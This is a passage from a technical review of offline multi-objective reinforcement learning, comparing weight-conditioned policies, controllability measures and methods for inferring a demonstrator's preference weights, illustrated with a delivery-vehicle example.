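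The formula also gives invalid weights when a return is negative. In the treasure task, where each step subtracts a point, a run that gained 10 points of treasure in five steps would have returns of (10,−5). The formula turns these into weights of about 0.67 and −0.33, but weights cannot be negative. The formula is best understood as describing the outcome a run achieved. That can be enough to group similar runs, but it is an unreliable estimate of what the driver wanted.

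### How the methods compare

Lin and colleagues compared their method with MORvS and with MO-CQL, a multi-objective form of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates of actions poorly supported by the data. The table gives some of the hypervolumes, in millions for Ant and Walker2d, tens of millions for Hopper and tens of thousands for Swimmer.

| Data | Behaviour policies | MORvS | MO-CQL | Squared-error cloning | Diffusion |
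| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, amateur | 5.61 | 5.81 | 6.28 | 5.49 | 6.15 |
| Swimmer, amateur | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
| Hopper, amateur | 1.97 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Ant, expert | 6.32 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.75 | 6.16 |
| Hopper, expert | 2.09 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| Walker2d, expert | 5.21 | 5.05 | 2.55 | 4.91 | 4.98 |

The diffusion version beat MORvS on four of the five amateur datasets, although MORvS used the recorded weights and the diffusion policy did not. This is consistent with the idea that value learning handles flawed data better. No method was clearly best on the expert data, and on Hopper the diffusion policy did much worse than plain squared-error cloning. Lin and colleagues write that their approach always had the highest hypervolume on amateur data, but on Ant their approach scored 6.15 and MO-CQL scored 6.28.

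Zhu and colleagues report a higher score for MORvS on the amateur Ant data, 6.07 instead of 5.81. They tested 501 weight vectors and took the median of five runs at each, while Lin and colleagues tested 101 and took the mean. Testing more weight vectors adds points to the set, which can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. Scores for the same method can therefore differ between papers by as much as scores for different methods. The comparison within the table avoids this problem, but the diffusion policy also had the advantage of 30 trial runs per weight vector.

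Value learning had a larger advantage on data collected with only one objective in mind. Lin and colleagues took nine datasets from a standard benchmark, in which the behaviour policies all had the same fixed aim, and scored the runs on two objectives. A version of their method came first on all nine. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the best trade-offs in the data had a hypervolume of 12.1 million, compared with 17.1 million for MORvS and 32.5 million for the diffusion policy. MORvS was at a disadvantage here because it needs recorded weights, and the weights had to be estimated from returns.

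### Weights that the data leave out

*MODULI* removes 30% of the D4MORL runs in two ways to imitate datasets that lack some weights. The *shattered* version has gaps inside the range of weights, and the *narrow* version lacks the runs at both ends.

Gaps inside the range of trade-offs did little harm. On the expert Walker2d data, MORvS scored 5.14 million with both the full data and the shattered data, which has such gaps, but 4.85 million with the narrow data, which lacks the ends of the range. The pattern on Ant is similar. A network can apparently fill in a missing trade-off between two in its training data, but has more trouble with trade-offs outside the range.

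*MODULI* proposes planning with a diffusion model, which generates a sequence of future states that suits the given weights and a requested return. A second network then works out which action leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. As in PEDA, the requested return has to be achievable, so the method scales each run's returns by comparing them only with those of runs whose weights were similar. In the vehicle example, the best possible score for a weight of 0.5 would then mean B's returns of (7,6). On the expert Walker2d data, the hypervolume was 5.20 million with this scaling and 2.70 million when the method scaled each objective by its highest and lowest values in the whole dataset.

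For weights outside the data, the method adds another network, called a slider. It learns how the noise prediction $\epsilon$ changes when the weights shift by a small amount $\Delta w$ (written here for two objectives):

$$\epsilon_{\text{slider}}(x, w) \approx \frac{\epsilon(x, w + \Delta w) - \epsilon(x, w - \Delta w)}{2\,\Delta w}$$

where $x$ is the noisy plan. If the user asks for a weight of 0.9 and the data stop at 0.7, the planner starts from its prediction for 0.7 and adds 0.2 times the slider's output. This extends the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. It should work if behaviour changes smoothly, as when a swimmer's strokes become wider with more weight on speed. It could not work for the delivery vehicle if the data covered only weights from 0.4 to 0.6. B is the best policy throughout that range, so there would be no trend to extend and no hint that A exists.

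The planner scored 5.10 million with the narrow Walker2d data, close to its 5.20 million with the full data. It had a higher hypervolume than MORvS on all six narrow expert datasets. But on the two Hopper tasks, MORvS came closer to the returns that a separate network predicted for the missing weights. The paper describes modest gains, with the planner partly filling the gaps and slightly extending the Pareto front at the ends.

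*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in stages, as is done with large language models. The policy is a transformer that generates sequences of states and actions by rectified flow, a method closely related to diffusion that learns to move from noise to data along straight paths. It first trains on a wide mixture of good and bad runs, then on only the best runs, which are those that no other run dominates and those that would be undominated if this first group were removed. An optional last stage adapts the policy to new weights or a new task with a few more examples. An additional loss term encourages the policy to behave differently for neighbouring weights.

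On the shattered and narrow expert data, the policy had a higher hypervolume than MODULI in 11 of 12 comparisons using the team's own scores for MODULI, and in 10 of 12 using the scores that *MODULI* reports. The margins are small, with a median gain of about 1% over 36 comparisons. Most of the benefit seems to come from the staged training, since replacing rectified flow with ordinary diffusion left the results almost unchanged. With 1,000 training steps on runs from the missing weights, the last stage raised the hypervolume in those regions on five tasks but lowered it on Hopper, from 19.5 to 18.9 million.

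The policy also accepts short descriptions such as "run economically", so users would not have to give numbers. But the researchers generated every description from the weights with fixed templates, so the tests do not show how the policy would respond to people's own words. Removing the text input made little difference on most tasks, but removing the numerical weights lowered the score on every task.

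### One planner per objective

The weights can also stay out of training altogether. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, first train a diffusion planner on the whole dataset. They then make one copy for each objective and fine-tune it on pairs of short recorded segments, so that it favours the segment with more reward on that objective. At deployment, the weights combine the copies' noise predictions:

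$$\epsilon(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, \epsilon_i(x)$$

Setting a weight to zero switches an objective off, and adding an objective means training one more copy.

It may seem odd that a speed planner and an energy planner could produce a good compromise between them. The reason lies in what each one learns. Suppose a planner should earn high returns $R$ but pays a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for departing from the distribution of runs $p_{\text{ref}}$ that the original planner learned. The best distribution is then proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. If $R$ is a weighted sum and the weights sum to 1, taking logarithms gives

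$$\nabla \log p^*_{\mathbf{w}}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, \nabla \log p^*_i(\tau)$$

where $p^*_i$ is the best distribution for objective $i$ alone. A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of this gradient, up to scale, which is why adding the predictions makes sense.

For the vehicle, suppose that A, B and C are equally common in the data and $\beta = 1$. The speed planner picks B about 5% of the time and A almost all the rest. The energy planner picks B about 2% of the time and C almost all the rest. Combined with equal weights, they pick B about 69% of the time and A or C otherwise, because B is the only policy that has more than a near-zero probability under both planners. With a smaller $\beta$, the combination would pick B more often, but each separate planner would pick it less often, and networks tend to estimate rare cases poorly. The formula is also exact only for finished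 plans. During sampling, the plans still contain noise, so the sum is an approximation.

On expert data, the hypervolumes were 6.21 million for Ant, 5.71 million for HalfCheetah and 5.16 million for Walker2d. *MODULI*, whose planner was given the weights in training, reports 6.39, 5.79 and 5.20 million. Leaving the weights out therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, at least on clean data. Li and colleagues did not report results on the amateur data, and they warn that their method struggles with noisy demonstrations, highly random environments and tasks with discrete actions.

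### Whether the policy responds to its weights

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on hypervolume, which measures the set of outcomes regardless of which weights produced each one. With the reference point (−1,−1), a vehicle that drives like B whatever weights it receives has a hypervolume of 56, while one that switches correctly between A and C but never learned B has only 21. A vehicle that learned all three policies but confuses A with C, so that it drives slowly when the user wants speed, gets the full 63, the same as a vehicle that makes no mistakes. But its average utility at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is 3.5, compared with 7.5 for the correct vehicle.

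*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in trained agents. It compares a weight-conditioned agent with two agents that did not receive the weights, on three games. In Snake and in a team battle game, an agent without a weight input had the highest hypervolume, and the difference in the battle game was large (1.33 against 0.37). Expected utility was also higher for the agent without a weight input in both games, because this metric assumes that the best available outcome will be chosen for every weight vector.

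To measure *controllability*, the team proposes running the agent at many weight vectors, ranking the vectors by their weight on an objective and again by the return on it, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, and a negative value means that it tended to bring a lower one. The weight-conditioned agent scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on the three objectives in Tetris. In Snake, it scored 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.16 for eating food and −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes.

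With three or more objectives, even the best policy can get a low score. Its return on an objective can fall as that objective's weight rises, because the other weights change at the same time and one of them may have been encouraging the same behaviour. With two objectives, the best policy's return on an objective never falls as the weight rises. Because the score uses only rankings, an agent that speeds up very slightly with each increase in weight could still score 1. These agents learned online, by playing the games, so their scores do not carry over directly to policies trained on fixed data.

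Yang and colleagues provide some related evidence for offline policies. They score how closely the direction of the achieved returns matches a reference outcome for the same weights, where 1 is a perfect match. After the second training stage, their policy scored at least 0.92 on 11 of the 12 shattered and narrow expert datasets. The exception was the shattered Hopper data with two objectives, where the second stage raised the hypervolume from 20.1 to 20.8 million, the best of any method, but lowered the alignment score from 0.92 to 0.56. MODULI scored 0.43 on the same data. On a task like this, an inference method could find exactly the right weights and the policy could still behave in a way that suits different ones.

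## Inferring weights by search and by regression

Suppose a recorded driver of the delivery vehicle earns returns of (7,6), the same as policy B, but the driver's weights are unknown. One way to infer them is to guess the weights, train an agent on them, compare its returns with the driver's and adjust the guess. Another is to train agents for many weight vectors in advance, record their returns, and train a network to predict the weights from the returns. Both approaches need an environment to train the agents in, so neither works offline without changes.

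### Guess, train and compare

Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed the search approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as highway driving. They use "apprenticeship learning" to mean learning a task from an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. These features serve as the objectives, and the expert's average discounted totals for them form a return vector $\mathbf{V}^E$.

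Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then picks weights that make the expert look better than the policies found so far, trains the best policy for those weights, measures its returns, and repeats until it can match the expert's returns closely enough. The simpler of their two rules for picking weights is the *projection method*. It keeps a running point $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$, which begins at the returns of the starting policy, and sets

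$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{V}^E - \bar{\mathbf{V}}$$

After each round, it moves $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$ to the point closest to $\mathbf{V}^E$ on the line from $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$ through the new policy's returns.

Suppose the search for the driver's weights starts with policy A. The first weights are (7,6) − (10,0) = (−3,6), since the method allows negative weights. C is the best policy for these weights, with a score of 60 against 15 for B and −30 for A. The point closest to (7,6) on the line from A to C is (5.5,4.5), so the next weights are (1.5,1.5), or 0.5 each after normalising. The best policy for equal weights is B, which matches the driver's returns, so the search ends.

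Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. The weights (−3,6) separate B from A, but they would poorly describe a driver who likes speed. Even the final weights may be wrong. If the driver's true weight on speed is 0.6, the search still returns 0.5, because both weights lead to B.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's weights. They guarantee performance instead, using the fact that

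$$\left|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{E}\right| \le \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{V}^{\pi} - \mathbf{V}^{E} \rVert$$

A policy whose returns are close to the expert's has nearly the same utility, whatever the true weights are. To get that close, the algorithm may have to mix several policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run. In that case, no single weight vector from the search is certain to reproduce the expert's behaviour. This is a drawback for a weight-conditioned policy, which takes one weight vector as input.

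To test the algorithm, one of the two researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. After 30 rounds of search, they looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The chosen policies imitated all five styles, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weight on collisions was slightly positive for this style (0.009), although the driver was not trying to hit anyone.

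*Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate weights from a person's decisions, then ranks the Pareto-optimal policies by those weights. Ikenaga and Arai's 2018 version applied the projection method to multi-objective tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that its main drawback is having to train another agent from scratch for every new guess at the weights.

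### Multiplicative updates

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the search as a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. Unlike in the projection method, no weight may be negative, so the designer must already know whether more of each feature is good or bad. Takayama and Arai combined this method with deep reinforcement learning in 2022 to infer weights in multi-objective tasks. In the form that Lu and colleagues give, the update is

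$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln k}{N}}\right)^{-(V_i - V_i^E)}$$

where $k$ is the number of objectives, $N$ is the number of iterations, and $V_i$ and $V_i^E$ are the agent's and the expert's returns on objective $i$. If the agent collects more of an objective than the expert did, the guess probably gave that objective too much weight, so the update lowers it.

With two objectives and 100 iterations, the number in brackets is about 1.118. If the agent exceeds the expert by 1 on an objective, the update multiplies that objective's weight by 1/1.118, or about 0.895. If both weights were 0.5 and the agent matched the expert on the other objective, the weights become about 0.472 and 0.528 after renormalising.

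In the vehicle example, suppose the first guess puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on energy. The trained agent drives like A, so its return is 3 higher than the driver's on speed and 6 lower on energy. The update multiplies the speed weight by 0.716 and the energy weight by 1.95. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives a speed weight of 0.595. B is the best policy at that weight, so the agent's returns match the driver's after one update.

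The step size depends on the units. If the energy figures were ten times as large, a guess of 0.97 would fall to about 0.03 in one step, far past the range of 0.851 to 0.952 in which B is best. Syed and Schapire prevent such jumps by rescaling the differences so that the exponent always has a magnitude between 0 and 1. With two objectives and 100 iterations, one weight can then shrink relative to the other by at most about 10.5% per iteration. The formula above omits this rescaling.

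Their guarantee again covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds, not the weights. But the number of rounds it requires grows only with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for the projection method. The mixture can also outperform the expert, because the method uses what the designer knows about which features are good. In a driving test, the demonstrator drove slowly, left the road and tried to hit other cars. The projection method copied this driver's 2.23 collisions per second, while the multiplicative method produced a faster driver with no collisions. The multiplicative method is therefore useful for getting a good policy, but its weights cannot be used to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do.

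Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, prove convergence for one such search, which adjusts the weights in small steps and moves them back into the permitted range whenever they leave it.

### Learning to map returns to weights

Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI), by Lu and colleagues, does the training in advance. It first trains an agent that can act on any weights. The agent keeps a separate table of action values for each weight vector in Deep Sea Treasure and uses a single weight-conditioned network for larger tasks. The agent then plays many episodes with different weights, and the method stores each episode's total reward vector with the weights that produced it.

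A second, small network learns from these pairs to predict weights from returns by minimising the squared error. To prepare it for imperfect experts, the 2023 version adds noise to 75% of the examples in the form of unnecessary steps. Once trained, the network infers the weights behind a new demonstration in under a second.

When several weights lead to the same behaviour, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of those weights. In the vehicle example, if training covers all weights evenly, returns of (7,6) lead to a prediction of about 0.515, the middle of B's range. The published treasure results fit this pattern. The network predicted 0.75 for the tenth treasure, which is optimal at weights from 0.51 to 1.00, and 0.42 for the ninth, which is optimal from 0.34 to 0.50.

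Under linear utility, a policy that is best for two weight vectors is also best for every weighted average of them, so predicting the average keeps the prediction within the range of weights for which the policy is best. But the prediction does not identify where in that range the expert's weights lie, and it would change if the training weights were distributed differently.

### Results on the treasure task

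Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with their own implementations of the projection and multiplicative methods. On the treasure task, they counted inferred weights as correct if they fell within the range for which the demonstrated treasure was optimal. DWPI was correct for all ten treasures, with both perfect and imperfect demonstrations. The projection method scored 80% with perfect demonstrations and 90% with imperfect ones, while the multiplicative method scored 90% and 80%, respectively.

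With ten cases, these gaps amount to one or two treasures. The multiplicative method's score for imperfect demonstrations is also uncertain, because the results table lists an estimate of 0.005 for the third treasure, which is outside its range of 0.08 to 0.09. Unless 0.005 is a misprint for 0.085, the score would fall to 70%.

The task is also easy for regression. The demonstrations came from trained agents, as did the network's training examples. An imperfect demonstrator took one or two extra steps, which changed the time penalty but not the value of the treasure. Since each treasure has a different value, the network could identify the right one from its value alone. A demonstrator who went to the wrong treasure, or who always misjudged one objective, would be a much harder test.

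In a 2024 follow-up, Lu and colleagues made the errors more varied. Their imperfect demonstrators sometimes took the second- or third-best action, and half the demonstrations for each weight vector were imperfect. DWPI was again 100% accurate on the treasure task. But for each inference, the network received the average returns of 100 demonstrations, which removes much of the random variation. An average of only three or four demonstrations would be noisier.

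### Time savings

The table gives the reduction in computing time that the two papers report for DWPI.

| Task | Against projection, 2023 | Against multiplicative, 2023 | Against projection, 2024 | Against multiplicative, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 77% | 71% | 95% | 88% |
| Item Gathering | 31% | 29% | 82% | 50% |
| Traffic | 16% | 16% | 88% | 68% |

The 2024 figures include the time to train both the agent and the inference network. DWPI has a further advantage with many experts, because it can reuse the trained network for each one, while the search methods have to start again.

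Much of this advantage probably comes from having one agent for all weights, not from the regression. A search could use the same agent and change its weight input in each round instead of training a new policy. It would still have to run the agent to measure its returns, but this usually takes far less computation than training. Neither paper tests such a search.

### Traffic and Item Gathering

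The Traffic task has five objectives, and Lu and colleagues tested four driving styles. No weight that DWPI inferred was off by more than 0.05, and the average error was about 0.016 for both perfect and imperfect demonstrations. These errors are small, but a few could still change the agent's behaviour. The "always safe" style has a weight of 0.09 on obeying traffic rules and 0.01 on saving steps, so avoiding one step on the road is worth about nine extra steps. DWPI inferred 0.04 for each, which makes it worth only one. The large weight on avoiding collisions might still keep the agent off the road, but the traffic rule itself would have much less influence.

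The utility figures also suggest that judging a method by how close its inferred weights are can overstate its success. With perfect demonstrations, DWPI's mean squared error in the weights was 97.7% lower than the projection method's, but its error in utility, measured by running an agent on the inferred weights, was 60.6% lower.

The comparison with the multiplicative method is less informative because that baseline failed. In seven of the eight Traffic tests, it put at least 98% of the weight on saving steps, and in the eighth it put 84% on avoiding walls. It never put more than 1% on collecting items, which accounted for 45% to 62% of the true weights. The missing rescaling is one possible cause, since step counts can differ by much more than the other returns. The same method recovered the rough shape of the Traffic weights in the 2024 experiments, so the failure does not seem inherent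 to it.

The projection baseline that DWPI beat may also have been weaker than the original method. Both DWPI papers describe it as searching for weights at random, but in Abbeel and Ng's version only the starting policy is arbitrary, and a formula determines every later guess.

Item Gathering has six objectives, and a second agent competes for the red items. The demonstrator may want this rival to succeed or fail, so the weight on the rival's success can be negative. In the 2023 experiments, a flag supplied the sign of this weight. The weights for the competitive and cooperative styles differed only in this sign, so the network did not have to infer whether the demonstrator was helping or hindering its rival.

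The remaining styles were also hard to tell apart. With perfect demonstrations, DWPI inferred a weight on red items of 0.07 for the cooperative style and 0.09 for both the "fair" and "generous" styles, and the other weights were nearly the same across all three. The true weight for the cooperative style was 0.30. The generous style's true weight is 0.00 in the paper's task description but 0.11 in its results, so the size of that error is unclear. Lu and colleagues report that in the 2024 version the network inferred the negative weight itself, and that the error in the resulting returns was about 75% lower than for either baseline.

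They also tried describing a demonstration by how often the agent visited each position instead of by its returns. This worked worse on the treasure task but better in Traffic, where chance affects the returns. Two drivers with the same weights may take the same route but get different returns because a car hits only one of them. Describing a demonstration by its returns can therefore lose evidence about what the driver was trying to do.

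### What the correctness proof assumes

Lu and colleagues offer a proof that a neural network can infer weights from returns. The proof uses the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. If a continuous function from returns to weights exists, some network can approximate it.

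The proof assumes that this function exists. Returns of (7,6) fit a range of weights, not a single one. The paper separately treats weights as equivalent if they lead to the same policy, or to nearly the same returns when the demonstrator is imperfect. Any weight in the range then counts as a correct output, but the proof does not show that such choices always form a continuous function.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and it does not specify how many examples training would need. It does not cover experts who differ from the agents that produced the training data. In *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, Lu (2023) assumes that average returns depend only on the expert's weights and on how the environment responds. A driver with a heavier vehicle would break this assumption. If the extra load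 lowered the energy return, the network would attribute the difference to the driver's weights.

### Working without an environment

A search uses the environment twice in each round, to train a policy for the guessed weights and to measure that policy's returns. A weight-conditioned policy trained offline can replace the training step, but the measurement step is harder to replace. The learner would have to estimate the returns with a critic, such as the one Lin and colleagues train for each objective, or with a model of the environment learned from the dataset.

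Errors in those estimates would then distort the weights. Suppose the policy responds correctly to its weights, but the critic estimates B's returns as (7,9) instead of (7,6). The driver's returns are (7,6), so under a multiplicative search starting from 0.5, the policy appears to save too much energy. The search raises the speed weight to 0.58, then 0.66, then 0.73, where the policy switches to A. A's returns are estimated correctly, so the search lowers the weight back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The search never converges, even though the policy already matched the driver's returns at the initial weight.

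Syed and Schapire sketch a more cautious solution for when nobody knows how the environment responds to actions. They estimate the response only for actions the expert took often, and send all other actions to an artificial "dead state", so the learner gains nothing by relying on guesses. Their bound on the number of expert runs grows with the cube of the number of states. For 100 states, four actions and an error of 0.1, its leading factor is 500 million, though such bounds are usually far from tight. An offline learner could build the model from the large training dataset instead of the demonstrations, as long as the dataset covers the actions the search will try.

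Adapting DWPI looks simpler if the dataset has weight labels, because its inference network could be trained on the recorded runs instead of on examples generated by running an agent. D4MORL has these labels, but most real datasets do not. Filling them in with Lin and colleagues' estimate from returns would only train the network to reproduce that formula and its errors. If the recorded drivers were amateurs, an expert's returns might also lie outside the range of the network's training data.

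Both kinds of method also need the returns of complete runs. A demonstration made up of single transitions from different parts of a trip does not provide these returns, even if it clearly shows how the driver handled each situation.

*Promptable Behaviors* avoids this difficulty by comparing actions instead of returns. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers a person's weights by finding those under which a weight-conditioned policy is most likely to take the demonstrated actions:

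$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{w})$$

Once the policy exists, this calculation needs only the recorded states and actions, so it can run offline and use single transitions. It relies on the policy's actions depending on the weights it receives. Otherwise, every weight vector explains the demonstrations equally well.

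## A probability distribution over weights, fitted to demonstrations

Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), by Lin and colleagues, fits a probability distribution over weight vectors rather than choosing the single vector that makes the demonstrated actions most likely. A single vector gives no indication of how many others would have done almost as well. Besides the actions, PDOA also uses how well the learned critic predicts the demonstrated transitions and how common each weight vector was in the training data.

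PDOA first trains a weight-conditioned policy on the fixed dataset, using either MORvS or MODF, Lin and colleagues' name for the diffusion method with a critic. When given demonstrations, it leaves that policy unchanged and searches for the weights to feed into it.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training dataset and $\mathcal{B}$ the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ once both are known:

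$$P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{B} \mid \mathbf{w}, \mathcal{D})\, P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})}{P(\mathcal{B} \mid \mathcal{D})}$$

The left side is the *posterior*. On the right, $P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the *prior*, the probability of the weights before observing any demonstrations. $P(\mathcal{B} \mid \mathbf{w}, \mathcal{D})$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that an expert with those weights would produce these demonstrations. The denominator is the same for every weight vector, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

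Suppose the delivery vehicle's speed weight can only be 0.5 or 0.8. In the training data, 70% of the runs used 0.5 and 30% used 0.8, and the demonstrations are four times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.5. The posterior probability of 0.8 is then $0.3 \times 4 / (0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 1)$, or about 63%.

The hard part is calculating the likelihood. If the $M$ demonstrated transitions are independent draws from the expert's behaviour, it is a product with three factors per transition:

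$$P(\mathcal{B} \mid \mathbf{w}, \mathcal{D}) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{M} P_{\mathbf{w}}(s_i)\; \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{w})\; P(s'_i, \mathbf{r}_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The three factors are the probability that the expert is in state $s_i$, the probability of choosing action $a_i$ there, and the probability of the next state $s'_i$ and rewards $\mathbf{r}_i$ given that state and action. The second factor uses the trained policy in place of the expert's.

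An offline learner has no direct access to the other two, because it can't run a policy many times to count how often the policy visits a state, or try an action to see how the environment responds. It could estimate both from the dataset, but Lin and colleagues point out that the best policies for different weights follow very different trajectories. The demonstrations may therefore be unlike any of the data used for the estimates.

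The third factor should in principle not matter, because how the vehicle responds to the accelerator does not depend on what its driver wants. This probability is the same for all weights, so it cancels out when they are compared. The state probability does depend on the weights, since a driver who cares mostly about energy rarely travels at top speed. A recording of a complete run includes the actions that brought the vehicle to that speed. But PDOA accepts isolated transitions, and for those the state itself is evidence about the earlier actions.

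### The critic as a substitute

Lin and colleagues replace the state and transition probabilities with a score based on the critic's *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. The critic estimates the return from a state and action. After one more step, the learner knows the reward for that step and can add the estimated value of the next state, which gives a second estimate of the same return. The TD error is the difference between the two. With several objectives it is a vector, and PDOA scores a transition by its squared length:

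$$\ell_{\text{TD}}(\mathbf{w}) = -\delta\, \left\lVert \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) - \left(\mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s',\mathbf{w})\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{V}(s',\mathbf{w})$ is the average of $\mathbf{Q}$ over the actions the policy would take in $s'$. MODF does not normally learn this function, so Lin and colleagues train an extra network for it. The constant $\delta$ sets how much the score counts, and they use 0.01.

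Suppose a recorded step of the vehicle earns rewards of (1,2) and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With a speed weight of 0.5, the critic values the next state at (20,30), so the second estimate is (1,2) + 0.9 × (20,30) = (19,29). If the first estimate was (19,30), the squared error is 1 and the score is −0.01. With a speed weight of 0.9, the critic values the next state at (40,10), so the second estimate is (37,11). If the first estimate was (40,15), the squared error is 9 + 16 = 25 and the score is −0.25. This transition therefore favours the weight of 0.5.

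The substitution follows earlier work, including *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022), which studies an agent whose dataset leaves open which environment it is in. In one example, a navigation agent has many recorded trips on main roads and only a few on a side street, which may be faster or may be congested. The agent does best if it tries the side street and turns back when it meets unexpected conditions. To update its beliefs exactly, the agent would need the probability of each observed transition under each possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues avoid modelling the environment by using a set of value functions, because a value function already combines the information about transitions and rewards that the policy needs.

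In that example, the hypotheses disagree about what will happen on the side street, so a value function built on the wrong one will make a bad prediction. Different weight vectors do not disagree in this way. The road, the vehicle and the reward vectors are the same for all of them. A perfect critic would satisfy

$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{V}(s',\mathbf{w})$$

for every $\mathbf{w}$ whenever the next state and rewards follow with certainty from the current state and action. Its TD error would be zero for all weights, and the score would reveal nothing about the expert.

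The score is useful only because real critics make informative errors. MODF's training loss pairs each transition with its recorded weights. The critic is therefore trained on high speeds most often when its weight input favours speed, and its errors there should be smaller. A small TD error then suggests that such transitions were common in the data for those weights, which is roughly what the missing state probability would have measured. Lin and colleagues likewise describe the score as partly a measure of how likely the transition was in training under the given weights. But a critic that generalized better would weaken this signal.

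The score can also favour certain weights for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. If the critic is more accurate at a speed weight of 0.3 than at 0.8 for all kinds of driving, the score will favour 0.3. The score also depends on the units. If a change of units makes the energy figures ten times as large, the energy part of the squared error becomes 100 times as large, so a value of $\delta$ that worked before may no longer be suitable.

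The preprint's version of this formula has $\mathbf{V}(s,\mathbf{w})$, the value of the current state, instead of $\mathbf{V}(s',\mathbf{w})$, probably because of a misprint. The TD error is defined using the value of the next state, as is the paper's loss for training the critic. With an accurate critic, the error as printed would equal $\gamma(\mathbf{V}(s',\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{V}(s,\mathbf{w}))$, which measures how much the value changed during the step and provides little information about the expert's weights. The experimental results cannot show which version the researchers ran, because consecutive states are usually similar and the two versions may give similar numbers. Lin and colleagues had not posted a corrected preprint by February 2026.

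### Scoring the actions

The second score is the log-probability of the demonstrated action under the policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$. MORvS has no critic, so PDOA with MORvS leaves out the TD score and uses only this score and the prior.

A diffusion policy does not provide this probability directly. Lin and colleagues use an approximation for which they cite Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Diffusion Policies For Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add noise to the demonstrated action $a$, let the policy reconstruct it as $\hat{a}$, and measure the squared distance between the two. If the policy would often choose $a$ under the given weights, it should reconstruct it well. The score should therefore be

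$$\log \pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2\right]$$

where the average is over random noise and noise levels.

The preprint omits the minus sign, which would make the score favour weights that reconstruct the demonstrator's actions poorly. Suppose the demonstrator sets the accelerator to 0.60, and the policy reconstructs this as 0.58 with a speed weight of 0.5 and as 0.95 with a weight of 0.9. The squared distances are 0.0004 and 0.1225, so the score favours 0.5 with the minus sign and 0.9 without it.

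An exact formula supports the minus sign. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) gives the log-probability of an action under a diffusion model as

$$\log p(a) = c - \frac{1}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon} \rVert^2\right] d\alpha$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the action, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the model's prediction of it, and $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. A larger error means a lower probability. The code behind PDOA's experiments probably has the correct sign, because Lin and colleagues report that the action score peaks near the target weights. With the printed sign, it would tend to peak far from them.

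Even with the sign corrected, the approximation is crude. If the policy reconstructs the action in a single step, the squared distance equals the noise-prediction error multiplied by the ratio of noise power to signal power. The same error therefore counts 81 times as much at a noise level where this ratio is 9 as at one where it is 1/9, whereas the exact formula weights all values of $\alpha$ equally. The approximate score can rank weight vectors sensibly, but its size is only loosely related to a true log-probability.

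### Fitting a Gaussian

PDOA scores each transition with $\ell_i(\mathbf{w})$, the sum of the TD score and the action score. The result also depends on a prior, which Lin and colleagues obtain by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the weights recorded in the training data.

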